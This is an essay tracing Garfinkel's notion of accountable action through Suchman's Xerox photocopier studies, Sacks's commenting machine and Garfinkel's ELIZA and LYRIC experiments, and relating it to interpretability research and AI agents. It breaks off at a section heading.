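# Accountable and Intelligible Machine Behaviour, and Its Relation to Interpretability Research

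## What it means for behaviour to be accountable, and what interpretability studies

In the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's sense, an action is accountable when a person does it so that others can see and say what it is. Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people make their actions understandable to one another, and its early studies dealt only with people. Lucy Suchman's *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021) extends the idea to machines. It is the text of a conference talk she gave in March 1986, when she was an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. She observed that designers of interactive machines want them to behave in ways that are "accountably rational", meaning reasonable or intelligible to the people who deal with them. This was her colleagues' aim, and she doubted that they could achieve it.

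The aim remains, though the machines have changed since the 1980s. People now talk with AI systems that answer fluently in ordinary language and that nobody programmed line by line, so even their makers often cannot tell why they gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the computations inside these systems. Whether their work might help make a machine's behaviour accountable or might answer a different question depends largely on what "accountable" means.

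### Accountable is not the same as held responsible

According to Koschmann's *Tracing the Seminal Notion of Accountability Across the Garfinkelian Œuvre* (2019), Garfinkel first used the term in 1967, near the start of *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, as part of his main proposal about how sociologists should work. Koschmann also finds elements of the idea in earlier writings. Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks sometimes hyphenated the word to bring out its literal meaning, that an account-able action is one people can give an account of. Crabtree, in *On the Practical Availability of Work-Practice*, quotes them on "observable-reportable, i.e., account-able phenomena".

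A woman joining a queue at a bus stop stands behind the last person, faces the same way, leaves a small gap and closes it when the line moves. The next arrival can see what she is doing and stands behind her without having to ask. If she had stood two metres to one side reading her phone, the next arrival would have had to ask whether she was in the queue. The actions that make up her queueing also let other people see that she is queueing.

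Words work the same way. *On "Technomethodology"* (Dourish and Button, 1998) uses the example of "hello". At the start of a conversation it is a greeting, but elsewhere it can be a bid for attention or an expression of derision or surprise. The speaker makes it a greeting by saying it at the start, and the hearer recognises it as a greeting because it comes there. Ethnomethodologists call this accountability "reflexive", because people use the same methods to produce actions and to recognise them.

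Dourish and Button complain that computer designers who borrowed Garfinkel's term kept confusing it with political or moral accountability, in which someone has to answer for what they did. In the queue, a man who walks to the front and boards first acts just as accountably as the woman who waits, since everyone present can see and say that he has jumped the queue. Holding him responsible, for instance by sending him to the back, is a further step. An action can also be accountable without anyone giving reasons aloud. Lehn (2017) points out in *Ethnomethodology* that people seldom have to explain themselves, yet for Garfinkel accountability is a feature of every action. An account is anything said or shown that makes an action understandable, whether it comes before, during or after the action.

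### Suchman's sentence and two kinds of self-explanatory machine

In her 1986 talk, Suchman said that the designer's project is to give the machine "grounds for behaving in ways that are accountably rational", by which she meant "reasonable or intelligible to others". She added that when the machine interacts with others, its behaviour must also respond to what they do. An almost identical sentence appears in her doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions*, which Xerox had issued as a research report the year before (Suchman 1985). The thesis has "the designer's objective now" where the talk has "the designer's project in this sense".

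In both texts the sentence follows a distinction between two things designers mean by calling a machine self-explanatory. In the older sense, a person can work out from the machine what its designer meant it for. Designers have presumably had this aim for as long as there have been tools. A handle that suits the hand shows people where to grab without their having to ask. In a manual, numbered steps show them what to do next, and a diagram shows them where.

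The newer sense arrived with computers. In this sense, the machine explains itself more as a person would, by making sense of what the user is doing and acting in a way that shows its reasons. The user now has to grasp intentions that are supposed to be the machine's own, as well as the designer's.

Suchman traced how designers drifted from the practical problem of giving instructions to the theoretical problem of building an intelligent partner. A printed manual lasts and costs little to copy, but every reader gets the same words. A good human coach watches the learner and chooses advice to suit the moment, though she has to do the work afresh each time. Computers seemed able to provide such tailored advice as cheaply as a manual. But besides the information itself, the machine would need a way to recognise the situation that called for each piece of it, and that situation consisted largely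 of what the user was doing.

### Sacks's commenting machine

Early in the talk, Suchman retold a thought experiment that Sacks had published in 1963. In her version, a machine at a trade show gives a running account of its own operations while several observers try to make sense of it. Sacks set his at an exhibition of industry and science, according to both the Japanese and Russian translations of his paper, *社会学的記述* (2013) and *Социологическое описание* (2006). His machine has two parts, one that does something and another that says aloud what the first is doing as it does it.

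Observers interpret the machine differently depending on what they already know. A layperson sees a machine that works and comments on its work. A foreign engineer can see what the machine does but does not know the language, so he might take it for a device that teaches English and match the words to the movements. A third observer knows the language and also understands the work. Sacks argued that only this observer can find the relation between the two parts problematic. If the words and the work diverge, he may decide that the description is poor, that the working part is faulty, or that the commentary is ironic or only a sketch, but he cannot tell from the machine alone which is right. The last observer, a naive scientist, knows neither the language nor the work, and would find it odd that anyone had built an object that seems to do the job of the science that studies it.

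Sacks meant this as a criticism of his own profession. He thought sociologists behaved like the third observer, always reconciling what people say with what they do, when they should have been describing both. Suchman took a simpler point from it. In her retelling, every observer has to work out how what the machine says relates to what it can be seen to be doing, and people face the same task with one another all day. Her version omits that someone who cannot follow the work independently cannot check the commentary, a detail that matters for machines.

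Mair, Brooker and colleagues (2021) later applied the thought experiment to AI in *Just what are we doing when we’re describing AI?* Their example was the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, made by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo against a human opponent. The move baffled onlookers, and the paper examines the layers of commentary about it and the trouble people had saying what kind of move it was.

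### The argument for accountable machines

Suchman's two texts contain the materials for a five-premise argument that machines should act in ways that are reasonable to the people around them. She did not lay the argument out step by step, and she accepted only some of its premises.

1. *A tool's designer must get across what the tool is for and, in some cases, why it behaves as it does.* Suchman accepted this. She added that a design never settles unequivocally what its maker intended, as archaeologists know, so designers can reduce the problem but never remove it.
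2. *Ever more complex machines are reaching people with ever less training, so the machine itself should do the explaining.* She granted the practical pressure, while calling the objective "somewhat paradoxical".
3. *Interaction requires that each party's words and actions make sense to the other.* She accepted this fully. It is how she defined interaction.
4. *People interact with computers and do not merely operate them.* She treated this as an open question. Computers react at once, people control them through language, and their workings are hidden. All three properties invite talk of interaction, but they do not establish that a machine shares an understanding with its user.
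5. *A designer can equip a machine to keep up its side: to find the significance of what the user does, and to have grounds of its own for responding.* Here lay her main doubt.

Together, these premises would imply that designers can and should build machines whose behaviour is accountably rational. Someone who accepts only the first three could instead ask for good tools with clear instructions, as some designers did. Suchman quotes one of them, Nickerson, who in 1976 preferred "user" to "partner" because nobody would call a participant in a conversation a user. She also notes an argument that designers would do best to show people how a computer differs from a participant in a conversation, since people who see a little human ability in a machine tend to assume it has the rest.

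Suchman doubted the last premise because of how she understood plans. AI researchers at the time assumed that a plan in the actor's head produces the action and gives it its meaning, so a machine could understand a user by recognising the user's plan. Suchman held that a plan is something people draw up, consult and cite. Carrying out a plan, however detailed, takes abilities that the plan does not specify, even when everything goes as planned. People have those abilities, but she argued that machines did not, based on watching people struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. She concluded that people and machines had such unequal means of making sense of their shared situation that designers would do better to build alternatives to conversation than to simulate it.

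She called building machines that can converse competently "a preposterous enterprise on the face of it", but also a unique place to study what conversation involves. In the 2021 afterword she maintained that the argument still held and that there had been "notably little progress" towards machines capable of social interaction. That judgement predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and needs testing against the systems that followed.

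### Four requirements

The following four conditions that a machine would have to meet are an interpretation of Suchman's sentence and the passages around it. She gave no such list herself, and she might not have endorsed them all.

1. Others can recognise what the machine is doing.
2. The machine can answer when someone asks about its action, in terms that fit the asker.
3. The machine responds to what others do, and it notices and repairs misunderstandings.
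4. The grounds that the machine states are the grounds that governed its action.

Recognisability comes from the phrase "intelligible to others", and it is hard to achieve. Dourish and Button describe a person who drags some files onto a folder. A progress bar fills to 40 per cent and the copying fails. The folder looks like any other, but it is on a distant machine, reached over a network. The user cannot tell whether the computer has written 40 per cent of the files to the distant machine or only read them from the near one, because the designers hid the details that would show this. In their view, a separate icon for distant folders would not solve the problem. The user needs to understand this particular copying operation, with this network and these files, and no designer can write that explanation in advance.

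The newer kind of self-explanatory machine can answer questions. Sacks allowed for this too. In one variant, his machine stays silent or plays music until someone asks a question, and only then describes what it is doing. The condition that answers should fit the asker comes from the comparison with the coach, where Suchman relied on a general maxim of communication that speakers should design what they say for their listener. Human experts also break this maxim. Suchman cites a study by Coombs and Alty of advisers who helped new computer users. In the sessions that users found unsatisfactory, the advisers gave only the recommended solution, without drawing out how the user saw the problem or explaining their own thinking.

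The last clause of Suchman's sentence is about responsiveness. She thought the part of responsiveness that machines most lacked was repair, which means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during an interaction. People do this constantly, with a "Sorry, which one?" or a "No, I meant Tuesday". The computer scientists Hayes and Reddy, whom she quotes, wrote in 1983 that the computer systems of the day could not take part in such clarifying exchanges, so a small misunderstanding was likely to end in complete breakdown. Joseph Weizenbaum had seen the same limit in ELIZA, his conversational program of the 1960s, which worked by concealing its lack of understanding.

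Even then, a machine could be responsive within narrow bounds. Suchman was impressed by WEST, a program that coached children playing an arithmetic game. It compared each move with the one an expert would have made, inferred which skills the child lacked, and offered advice, but never on two turns in a row. It could do this because the keyboard input contained everything relevant about the child's play.

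The requirement about grounds has the weakest support in the text. The word "grounds" favours it, since designers are to give the machine grounds *for behaving*, which suggests reasons that affect what the machine does rather than an explanation made up for observers. But the gloss that follows, "reasonable or intelligible to others", weakens the case, because a machine might satisfy it even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with how it worked.

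### Language models and the study of their insides

Language models have made this last requirement urgent. A language model is a program that responds to text by producing more text, one small piece at a time, calculating which piece is likely to come next. Developers train a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, to do this calculation rather than writing its rules themselves. Training on enormous quantities of text adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts well. Further training turns the model into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. When someone types a question, the network converts it into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. Anyone with full access to the model can print them out, but can't interpret them without further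 analysis.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by finding what its internal computations do. Researchers may look for a pattern of activations that appears whenever a certain idea is involved, then alter the pattern to see whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. Explainable AI is judged differently, since it covers methods that explain a system's outputs to users, whether or not the explanations describe its inner workings. One example is lending software that lists the main factors behind a refusal, an explanation the law sometimes requires.

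An account is faithful when it states what actually produced the behaviour. It can be faithful or intelligible without being both. A refused customer may find the list of factors clear even though the software reached its result in some other way, while a correct description of the activations would not help her understand the decision. Sacks's observers could at least see the working part, but a person reading a chatbot's explanation of its own answer sees only the words. The chatbot produces that explanation by the same sort of hidden calculation that produced the answer.

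### Why the requirement about grounds is disputed

Any behaviour can be interpreted in indefinitely many ways, so something has to settle what a given action is. Suchman wrote that psychologists look inside the actor's head, for beliefs, desires and intentions, while students of social life look at the relations among the people involved and at their circumstances. Ethnomethodologists take the second approach. For them, the woman at the bus stop is queueing because of how she stands among the others, and a brain scan would not change that. If accountability is public in this way, a machine that acts recognisably, answers sensibly and repairs misunderstandings has done everything accountability requires, whatever its activations are.

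The dispute is older than language models. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's, whatever went on inside it. Weizenbaum denied that ELIZA was intelligent because he knew how simple its procedures were. Suchman saw a difficulty with Weizenbaum's view. Anyone who thinks the process matters as well as the behaviour has to say in what respect two processes must be the same. If they must give the same outputs for the same inputs, the test is about behaviour again. If they must be the same in any other respect, there is no behavioural test for it.

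Humans may not meet the requirement themselves. Suchman began her thesis with a contrast between two navigators, taken from the anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Gerald Berreman. The European navigator charts a course and can cite it when asked to explain what he is doing. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, steers by wind, waves, current and stars, and can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that both men steer by responding to conditions as they arise, even though only the European seems able to give the grounds for his action, and that the European's plan leaves out most of these responses. On her view, people who explain an action by citing a plan give a plausible account that is good enough for practical purposes but does not record what drove them.

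That weakens the case for demanding more of machines but does not defeat it. The layperson in Sacks's story needs a description only good enough to let the encounter go on, and can ignore a misunderstanding until it causes trouble. That is sensible at a bus stop, but somebody deciding whether to rely on a machine in new situations needs more, because an account that fits the machine's behaviour so far without describing what produced it may fail on the next case without warning. People get by with loose accounts of one another partly because they have similar bodies and upbringings and learned language in similar ways, and nobody can assume that a machine shares this background.

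Ethnomethodology has also produced a position in between. Dourish and Button wanted computers to offer accounts of their own activity as it happened, and they saw that such accounts would have to draw on the computers' internal workings. They proposed building systems that contain a simplified model of their own workings, causally connected so that a change in either the model or the behaviour changes the other. An account drawn from such a model would be both public and tied to the mechanism. However, their proposal concerned software that people design piece by piece. The developers of a language model have no such design to connect an account to, so interpretability researchers have to reconstruct one after the fact.

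Even a successful reconstruction would leave open which steps to include in an explanation. In the same paper, Sacks discussed the view, widely accepted among sociologists, that no description of a concrete thing ever seems complete and that the writer must end with "et cetera", however long the description is. He denied that anyone had shown this to hold for every science, and attributed the problem to descriptions written in a language that nobody had yet analysed, which rely on experience that writer and reader share. The calculation behind a single sentence from a language model can be recorded in full, but the record contains billions of arithmetic steps, and a usable explanation has to be far shorter. Someone still has to choose the few steps that count as the grounds, and a customer, an engineer and a judge would choose different ones.

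## The photocopier that was meant to explain itself

Suchman's doubt that designers could give a machine its own grounds for acting came from watching people try to make photocopies. Xerox was building increasingly versatile copiers to stay ahead of its competitors. Duguid (2012) explains in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* that a hundred functions give a manufacturer no advantage if customers can use only the three or four that a rival's machine also offers. Longer instructions tended to overwhelm people, and someone is said to have proposed a second set to explain the first. Xerox then tried to build a copier that would understand what its user was doing and guide her through the job.

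Before studying that system, Suchman had spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users operate the same copier with printed instructions. She had heard that customers found it "too complicated", which puzzled the designers, since even a complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. She could see that the users were confused, but so was she, and she concluded she would need video to find out what was going wrong.

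### Pairs of beginners on film

For her thesis, Suchman filmed people using the new "expert help system", a computer and screen attached to a large copier, for the first time. She chose tasks that had given new users trouble in real offices, then left people to do them. She wanted beginners because the designers meant the machine to need no introduction, and because beginners' troubles expose work that a practised user does without noticing. Ignorance of computers does not explain the trouble she filmed, since the two baffled men in her best-known film were, according to Duguid, a senior computational linguist and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research.

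Some people worked in pairs, which Suchman encouraged but did not require. Either person could have made the copies alone, but someone working alone has little reason to talk. Two people have to tell each other what the task is, what they have already done and why they should choose one next step over another. Suchman could learn all this by listening, without asking anyone to think aloud. She recognised that collaborating also shaped what they said, but deliberately set that aside to concentrate on their dealings with the machine.

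### How the copier interpreted its users

The designers had good reasons to expect that they could predict a copying job. People use a copier to get copies, the machine can do only certain jobs, the steps come in a partly fixed order, and a designer can specify what counts as completing each one. The system relied on this predictability to interpret its users, as Suchman sets out:

1. The user answers questions on the screen about the original and the copies she wants, such as whether the document is bound and whether the copies should be two-sided. Her answers fill in a job description, which the program treats as her goal.
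2. The job description selects a stored plan, a series of steps with conditions attached.
3. The screen presents the plan as instructions, a few at a time. The last instruction on each screen calls for an action that the machine can detect, such as closing a cover or selecting Start.
4. When the machine's state changes, the program compares it with the plan. It begins at the final step and works backwards until it finds a condition that does not hold, then displays the instruction for meeting it.

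The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was following the plan. A detected action therefore meant whatever the plan required at that point.

One of the tasks was to make two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose sheets in its automatic feeder, so users first had to copy the journal page by page to make a loose master copy. They raised a large hinged unit called the Bound Document Aid. For each page, they laid the journal on the glass underneath, slid a small cover over it and selected Start, then slid the cover back to place the next page. They lowered the unit only when the master copy was complete.

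By working backwards through the plan, the program spared people needless instructions. One pair discovered that their journal was larger than standard paper and began again with the reduction setting. Because the small cover was still closed, the program skipped the instructions for opening the unit and placing the page and went straight to Start, as one of the users had predicted. It had no record of their first attempt and could not detect whether anything lay on the glass.

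The same method later misled this pair. They had finished the loose master and wanted to make two-sided copies from it, but they left the job description unchanged because they were still copying a bound journal. The screen showed an instruction to open the unit for bound documents. They expected the machine to move on once it detected that they had done that part. After some waiting, one of them lifted the unit and put it down again, hoping to fool the machine. This would have worked with the small cover. Eventually they changed their answer to say that the document was not bound. The program could not detect that their original description fit the job as a whole but not the stage they had reached.

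### The four-column transcript

Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns to compare the users' understanding of events with the program's. The first column held what users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could. The third showed the machine's response, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for it. Only the two middle columns were available to both the user and the machine, but most of what made the users' actions understandable was in the first. In her conference talk, Suchman said the machine's access to those actions was like looking through a pinhole.

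The table below condenses what happened to one pair after they had placed a page on the glass.

| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Users' actions it could detect | What the machine showed | Designer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read out the instruction to slide the document cover over the original. One has a hand on the large hinged unit. | None | Instructions to place the page and close the document cover | The page needs covering before printing |
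| "Just push it down." | They shut the whole unit | Instruction to open the unit | Copying a bound document requires an open unit, and this one is shut |
| "Oh, we already did that." They study the screen, then ask each other what to do now. | None | The same instruction | Nothing has changed, so the condition is still unmet |

The users had mistaken the unit for the document cover, a much smaller part inside it. Shutting the unit undid an earlier step, so the program returned to that step. In another pair, one user took the change of screen as proof that they had done the right thing. Her partner objected that she had "just banged it down" instead of sliding anything to the left as instructed, but they carried on.

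Suchman explained such mistakes by the expectations people bring from conversation. People take a new instruction to mean that their last action was right, and silence to mean that it is unfinished. They take a repeated instruction to mean either "do it again" or "you got it wrong". In conversation, it doesn't mean that the listener has just unknowingly undone an earlier step, so the users had no ready way to interpret the loop. One of them decided that the machine was about to make the copy by itself. When nothing happened, she reread the explanation that opening the unit allowed the user to place the document, and inferred that the page was badly placed. She was assuming that the copier could inspect the page, which it could not. Another pair got out of the loop by repeating the steps and noticing the small cover the second time.

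People caught in the loop at least came to suspect that something was wrong. In a case that Suchman calls a garden path, neither the users nor the machine had any sign of trouble until later. Two users wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. The screen displayed an instruction to load all the pages into the feeder, but they seem not to have read it, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. One of them put in the first page, selected Start and received four copies. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, looking at the screen for an answer. The screen showed only that the copies had been made, which was true whether the document had one page or several.

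She then replaced the first page with the second. The program treated the job as nearly finished, and there was still a document in the feeder, so the screen told her to remove the original. She replied that she had removed it and put in the second. The program would not continue until the feeder was empty, but she was waiting for the machine to copy the page in it.

The opposite mistake also occurred. A pair who had asked for five copies saw one come out and started looking for a fix, though nothing had gone wrong. The page they saw was the first page of the loose master, and the five copies were to come later.

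A colleague standing nearby could have cleared up any of these misunderstandings with a sentence, having heard the question and understood what it was about. Suchman concluded that misunderstandings that are trivial between people became "fatal" at the copier. She studied how they arose on one machine, not how often they occurred. She acknowledged that the designers could have added a test for a single page in the feeder, but regarded this as a substitute for what an observer learns by listening. The copier had very few sensors and also interpreted their readings rigidly, so we cannot tell from her recordings how much of the trouble better sensors alone would have prevented.

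### Plans as resources

The designers relied on the view of plans that Suchman disputed. She saw plans as resources for acting and for giving accounts of action, and she illustrated this with a story from the philosopher John Searle, who credited it to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes to the supermarket with a list of beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists, but if both lists say bacon and the man has bought pork chops, the detective can correct the error by changing a word, while the shopper cannot.

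Suchman added that the shopper's list leaves out most of what he does, such as deciding which aisle to try first, finding the bread and choosing between brands. He can use it to find his way round the shop and later to explain why he came home with beans. She thought plans were vague with good reason, because people make them before they know the circumstances in which they will act. Afterwards, a plan makes a tidy account of what they did because they treat everything it left out as irrelevant.

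It takes experience to know which omitted details matter. Suchman cites a study by Amerine and Bilmes of a primary-school science lesson in which the children were supposed to treat two pans of water as equivalent. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the class decided that the second was "luckier", and soon nobody used the first. Their reasoning was not illogical, but they had not yet learned that the choice of pan didn't matter to the experiment.

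Many readers have misread Suchman as arguing that there are no plans, only improvised responses, a caricature that Dourish and Button called "disturbingly common". A milder misreading is that people do plan, but improvise only when the plan fails. Suchman rejected this too in her 2021 afterword, writing that carrying out a plan is "always, and necessarily, a situated activity", including when the plan succeeds.

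In one successful step, the copier's screen showed two women an instruction to pull a latch and lift up to the left. One read it aloud while the other struggled with the latch. The reader repeated the instruction, and her partner looked at the picture, said "Oh, the whole thing" and raised the unit. They then had to work out which line on the glass was the "registration guide". The step went exactly as the designers had planned, and the machine detected only the raising of the unit. But the plan did not specify which object the words referred to, or what to do when the latch resisted.

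The plan directly determined what the copier's program did, but Suchman's users had to discover it through the instructions. Her argument shows that a plan alone is not enough to produce a person's action. It leaves open whether a machine could acquire the other abilities needed to carry out a plan.

### Vera and Simon's defence of symbols

The best-known reply came from the school of thought she was criticising. Its members held that thinking consists of operations on symbols that represent the world, and that computers can perform them as well as people can. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) described their opponents as claiming that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and that symbolic models cannot account for rapid interaction with a changing environment. Vera and Simon disputed both claims and argued that symbolic systems could handle situated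 action.

An obvious strength of the defence is that a symbolic program need not follow a fixed list of steps. It can take in new information, revise its representation of the situation and use that to choose its next step. The copier's program did a little of this whenever it checked the state of the machine and skipped an instruction. In *Situated Decision-Making and Recognition-Based Learning*, from the same year, Vera, Lewis and Lerch (1993) similarly set out to apply symbolic theories to interactive tasks.

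Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal *Cognitive Science* with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. As Duguid explains her position, she never offered situated action as an alternative to planning. She wanted to understand how people use plans, which they have to interpret in the situation before a plan can guide anything. Critics who thought she was denying that people plan could easily refute that claim, since people obviously do. *Situated cognition*, a later paper on the dispute, accepts that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims made for situated action, but argues that they overlooked an important reading of it.

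The two sides were partly answering different questions. A symbolic program that coped well with changing circumstances would show that machines can respond to situations, which one study of a copier with few sensors cannot rule out. It would not show that a person's plan contains everything the person does. But Suchman also wrote in 2021 that relating plans to circumstances was a profound and unsolved problem for machines, and later machines can prove that claim wrong.

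### Accounts that are tied to behaviour

Dourish and Button accepted that people improvise and asked what a computer could give them to improvise with. They proposed a system with a simplified and causally connected model of its own workings, using a technique from programming-language research called reflection. Such a system has two interfaces. A person uses the first to ask for a job in the usual way, and the second to see how the system is doing the job and change some of its methods.

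*Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts*, by Dourish, Adler and Smith, shows why this is needed with the example of a digital copier. Someone requests six two-sided copies of a 20-page document, and the copier runs out of paper halfway through. Depending on how it works, it may have finished three copies or made half of each of the six. A general-purpose control screen, built separately from the copier, can't reliably determine which. If the copier describes its own procedure, the screen can show the user what has been printed.

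They also worked through the failed file copy in which the progress bar stops at 40 per cent. In their model, the data pass through a chain of containers, from the file on the near disk, through temporary stores and the network, to the file on the distant disk. A rule at each link controls when data move on, and the progress bar measures the flow at one link.

Suppose the files total 100 megabytes and the bar measures the first link. It stops at 40 per cent because the computer has read 40 megabytes from the near disk. If someone had unplugged the network cable beforehand, none of that data would have reached the distant disk, and a bar measuring the last link would show zero. Dourish and colleagues point out that the bar can also reach 100 per cent before the distant disk reports that it filled up after taking only 40 megabytes. An account that shows the chain and which link the bar measures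 lets the user tell these cases apart and decide whether to check the cable or clear some space. Dourish and Button wanted the account available during ordinary copying too, so that someone could judge whether the job would finish before her ride home arrived.

Because of the causal connection, the account comes from the running system and stays current as the system changes. Without this connection, a separately written status message can be wrong with nothing in the system correcting it.

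The account can be incomplete despite this connection. Dourish and colleagues distinguish accuracy from precision. An account must be correct in its own terms but may leave out a great deal. They would allow a copier that handles several sheets at once to describe itself as handling one at a time, provided it can put itself into a state that fits the simpler description whenever someone could observe or interrupt it. Such an account is reliable whenever a person might act on it, though simplified in between. Designers still have to choose which details to include, and they may choose badly for a particular user. Both papers rely on worked examples and report no trials with users.

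An account of this kind would have helped with some of the problems at Xerox. A screen showing that the large unit was shut and the small cover open would probably have revealed the loop. The woman who loaded one page at a time would have benefited less. The copier detected a document in the feeder but not that other pages were missing, so even an accurate account of what it had detected would have been consistent with her misunderstanding.

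### What has changed with AI agents

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, receive far more information than the copier did. An agent helping with a report can read the request, the earlier conversation, the files and often the user's screen. If the woman at the feeder had typed her question about the four copies to such an agent, it would have received the words that the copier did not, and it could have corrected her using ordinary knowledge of copiers. Much of what Suchman put in her first column would now belong in the second.

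Her claim that machines cannot relate plans to circumstances no longer holds in general. Without developers writing out the steps of each task, an agent can draft a plan, try a step, read the error message and change course, and this is now routine within software. But her description of human plans fits these agents better than it fitted the copier, whose plan fixed what it did. An agent's to-do list is more like the shopper's, since it guides the work without determining all of it and may later serve as a tidy account of what happened. Some models also produce a running account by writing out their reasoning as they work, which raises the same question of how closely the account matches what produced the action.

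An agent still has no access to a remark that no microphone picks up, or to a reason for the task that the user never mentions. People's goals also change as they work, as they did for the pair who left "bound" in the job description, so an agent that sticks to the original request can correctly complete a task the user no longer wants. A brief report of success can still be ambiguous. If an agent reports that it has updated the files, a user who meant every file and a user who meant only today's will both assume it did what they wanted.

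These conclusions are inferences from what agents can and cannot take in. To find out how often such misunderstandings occur, and how often agents repair them, researchers could repeat Suchman's study by filming pairs of people using an agent for the first time and sorting the record into her four columns. The fourth column, which held the designers' reasons for each of the copier's screens, would be the hardest to fill in. The copier's designers had worked out those reasons in advance, but nobody does this for an agent's individual actions, and a user may see only a few lines about hundreds of steps. A researcher would have to reconstruct the reasons from the agent's records or from the computations inside the model.

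## ELIZA and today's chatbots: how people supply the sense

Users of the Xerox copier read meanings into its screens that its designers had not intended, and this often misled them. Twenty years earlier, people typing to Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had read just as much into its replies, and some came away convinced that it understood them. The results differed partly because copier users needed to make copies, while ELIZA's users only needed the conversation to continue.

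### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. In *ELIZA* (1966), he claimed only that the program made "certain kinds" of conversation with a computer possible. The program took its lines from a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who gave little advice and turned patients' statements back to them.

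In one exchange that Weizenbaum published, the user typed "I am unhappy" and ELIZA replied, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" The program arrived at this in three steps:

1. *Keyword.* It searched the sentence for words listed in the script. Each had a rank, and the program used the highest-ranking one it found.
2. *Rule.* It applied a rule attached to that keyword, which broke the sentence into parts and picked out "unhappy".
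3. *Template.* It put "unhappy" into the gap at the end of a stored sentence.

*ELIZA* calls the rules that take sentences apart "decomposition rules" and the rules that build the reply "reassembly rules". The words "coming here" in a reply sound like attention to a patient's situation, but Weizenbaum had written them before any conversation began. If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could reply "Please go on".

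Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Users could therefore mistake ELIZA's lack of knowledge for a therapist's technique. Even some of Weizenbaum's office staff, who knew that it was a program, wanted time alone with it. He later described such reactions as "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

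Weizenbaum denied that ELIZA understood anything, because he could list everything it did. But in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on a conversation's purpose.

### The counsellor who answered at random

Garfinkel had already found how little an adviser needs to say. In a late 1950s experiment described in *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), he told students that they were helping to explore a new kind of psychotherapy. Each student spoke to a counsellor through a microphone about a serious personal problem, asking only yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student commented on it with the microphone muted. The experimenter had chosen the answers at random in advance, so they had nothing to do with the questions.

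The students still took the answers as advice. Some reported that they knew "in a glance" what the counsellor was talking about. When an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he had in mind.

Suppose a student asks a counsellor whether he should change his course of study and is told "yes", then asks whether his father would accept the change and is told "no". He may conclude that the counsellor sees the father as the real obstacle and had been urging him to stand up for himself. The second answer has changed how he understands the first, and his next question will build on both.

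Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. A person treats a remark or action as evidence (a "document") of an underlying pattern, such as the counsellor's view of the case. The person then uses that supposed pattern to interpret the next remark, which fills out the pattern further. Garfinkel thought that all commonsense knowledge of society depends on this method. It works well with real advisers, whose remarks are often just as brief. His experiment showed that people can also use it to find coherent advice in remarks that have no underlying pattern. The students had good reason to look for a pattern, since they believed they were talking to a counsellor.

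### Garfinkel's work with ELIZA and LYRIC

Garfinkel saw a similar arrangement in programs like ELIZA. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, he observed that their makers seemed to consider them successful when users found the exchange reasonable. He also pointed out that a researcher could read the rules behind the machine's half of the conversation, so any sense the rules did not account for must have come from the user.

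Garfinkel never published this work, and Eisenmann and colleagues reconstructed it from the printouts, recordings and notes in his archive. At Harvard in 1967 and 1968, he met regularly with researchers who were using ELIZA. At a recorded meeting in March 1968, he said that ELIZA supplied "one half" of an exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing until "the other violinist" joined in. Weizenbaum had tried to demystify the program by explaining its functions. Garfinkel agreed that the functions were not mysterious, but he thought the interesting part was what users did with the output.

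On this view, ELIZA's users were making the ordinary assumptions of conversation and were not deluded. People enter any conversation assuming that the other party is competent and follows the same rules, and they keep assuming this until something shows otherwise. Garfinkel called these assumptions trust conditions. Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that ELIZA's users kept following the rules, did extra work because the program could not follow them, and found the conversation more satisfying as a result. The archive contains an explanation of how this satisfaction could arise, but no measurements of it.

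In early 1969, at UCLA, Garfinkel and his student William Korn turned to LYRIC, a similar program originally meant for teaching physics and mathematics. The archive holds fifteen runs. In one, Garfinkel typed little but "Uh", "Well" and rows of dots. When he typed "Well", the program replied that it understood perfectly and asked him to tell it more. After several more such exchanges, it replied that its opinion wasn't important and then printed "MACHINE DOWN". In another run, Korn typed in the words of a Beatles song until the program excused itself and returned control to its "supervisor". Korn also wrote a script that answered "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", including in a message about problems with "my mother".

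Garfinkel left no full explanation, but Eisenmann and colleagues infer that he wanted these breakdowns because each one exposed something that users normally contribute without noticing. The experimenters did the typing themselves, so the runs are better evidence about the scripts than about ordinary users.

In a note on one printout, Garfinkel distinguished the finished transcript, a "docile text", from the conversation as someone goes through it for the first time. This distinction helps to explain why he and Weizenbaum saw the same program so differently. Someone reading the transcript afterwards can see a program rearranging words, but the person at the keyboard has to make sense of each reply before knowing what will come next.

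### Judging by conduct and judging by mechanism

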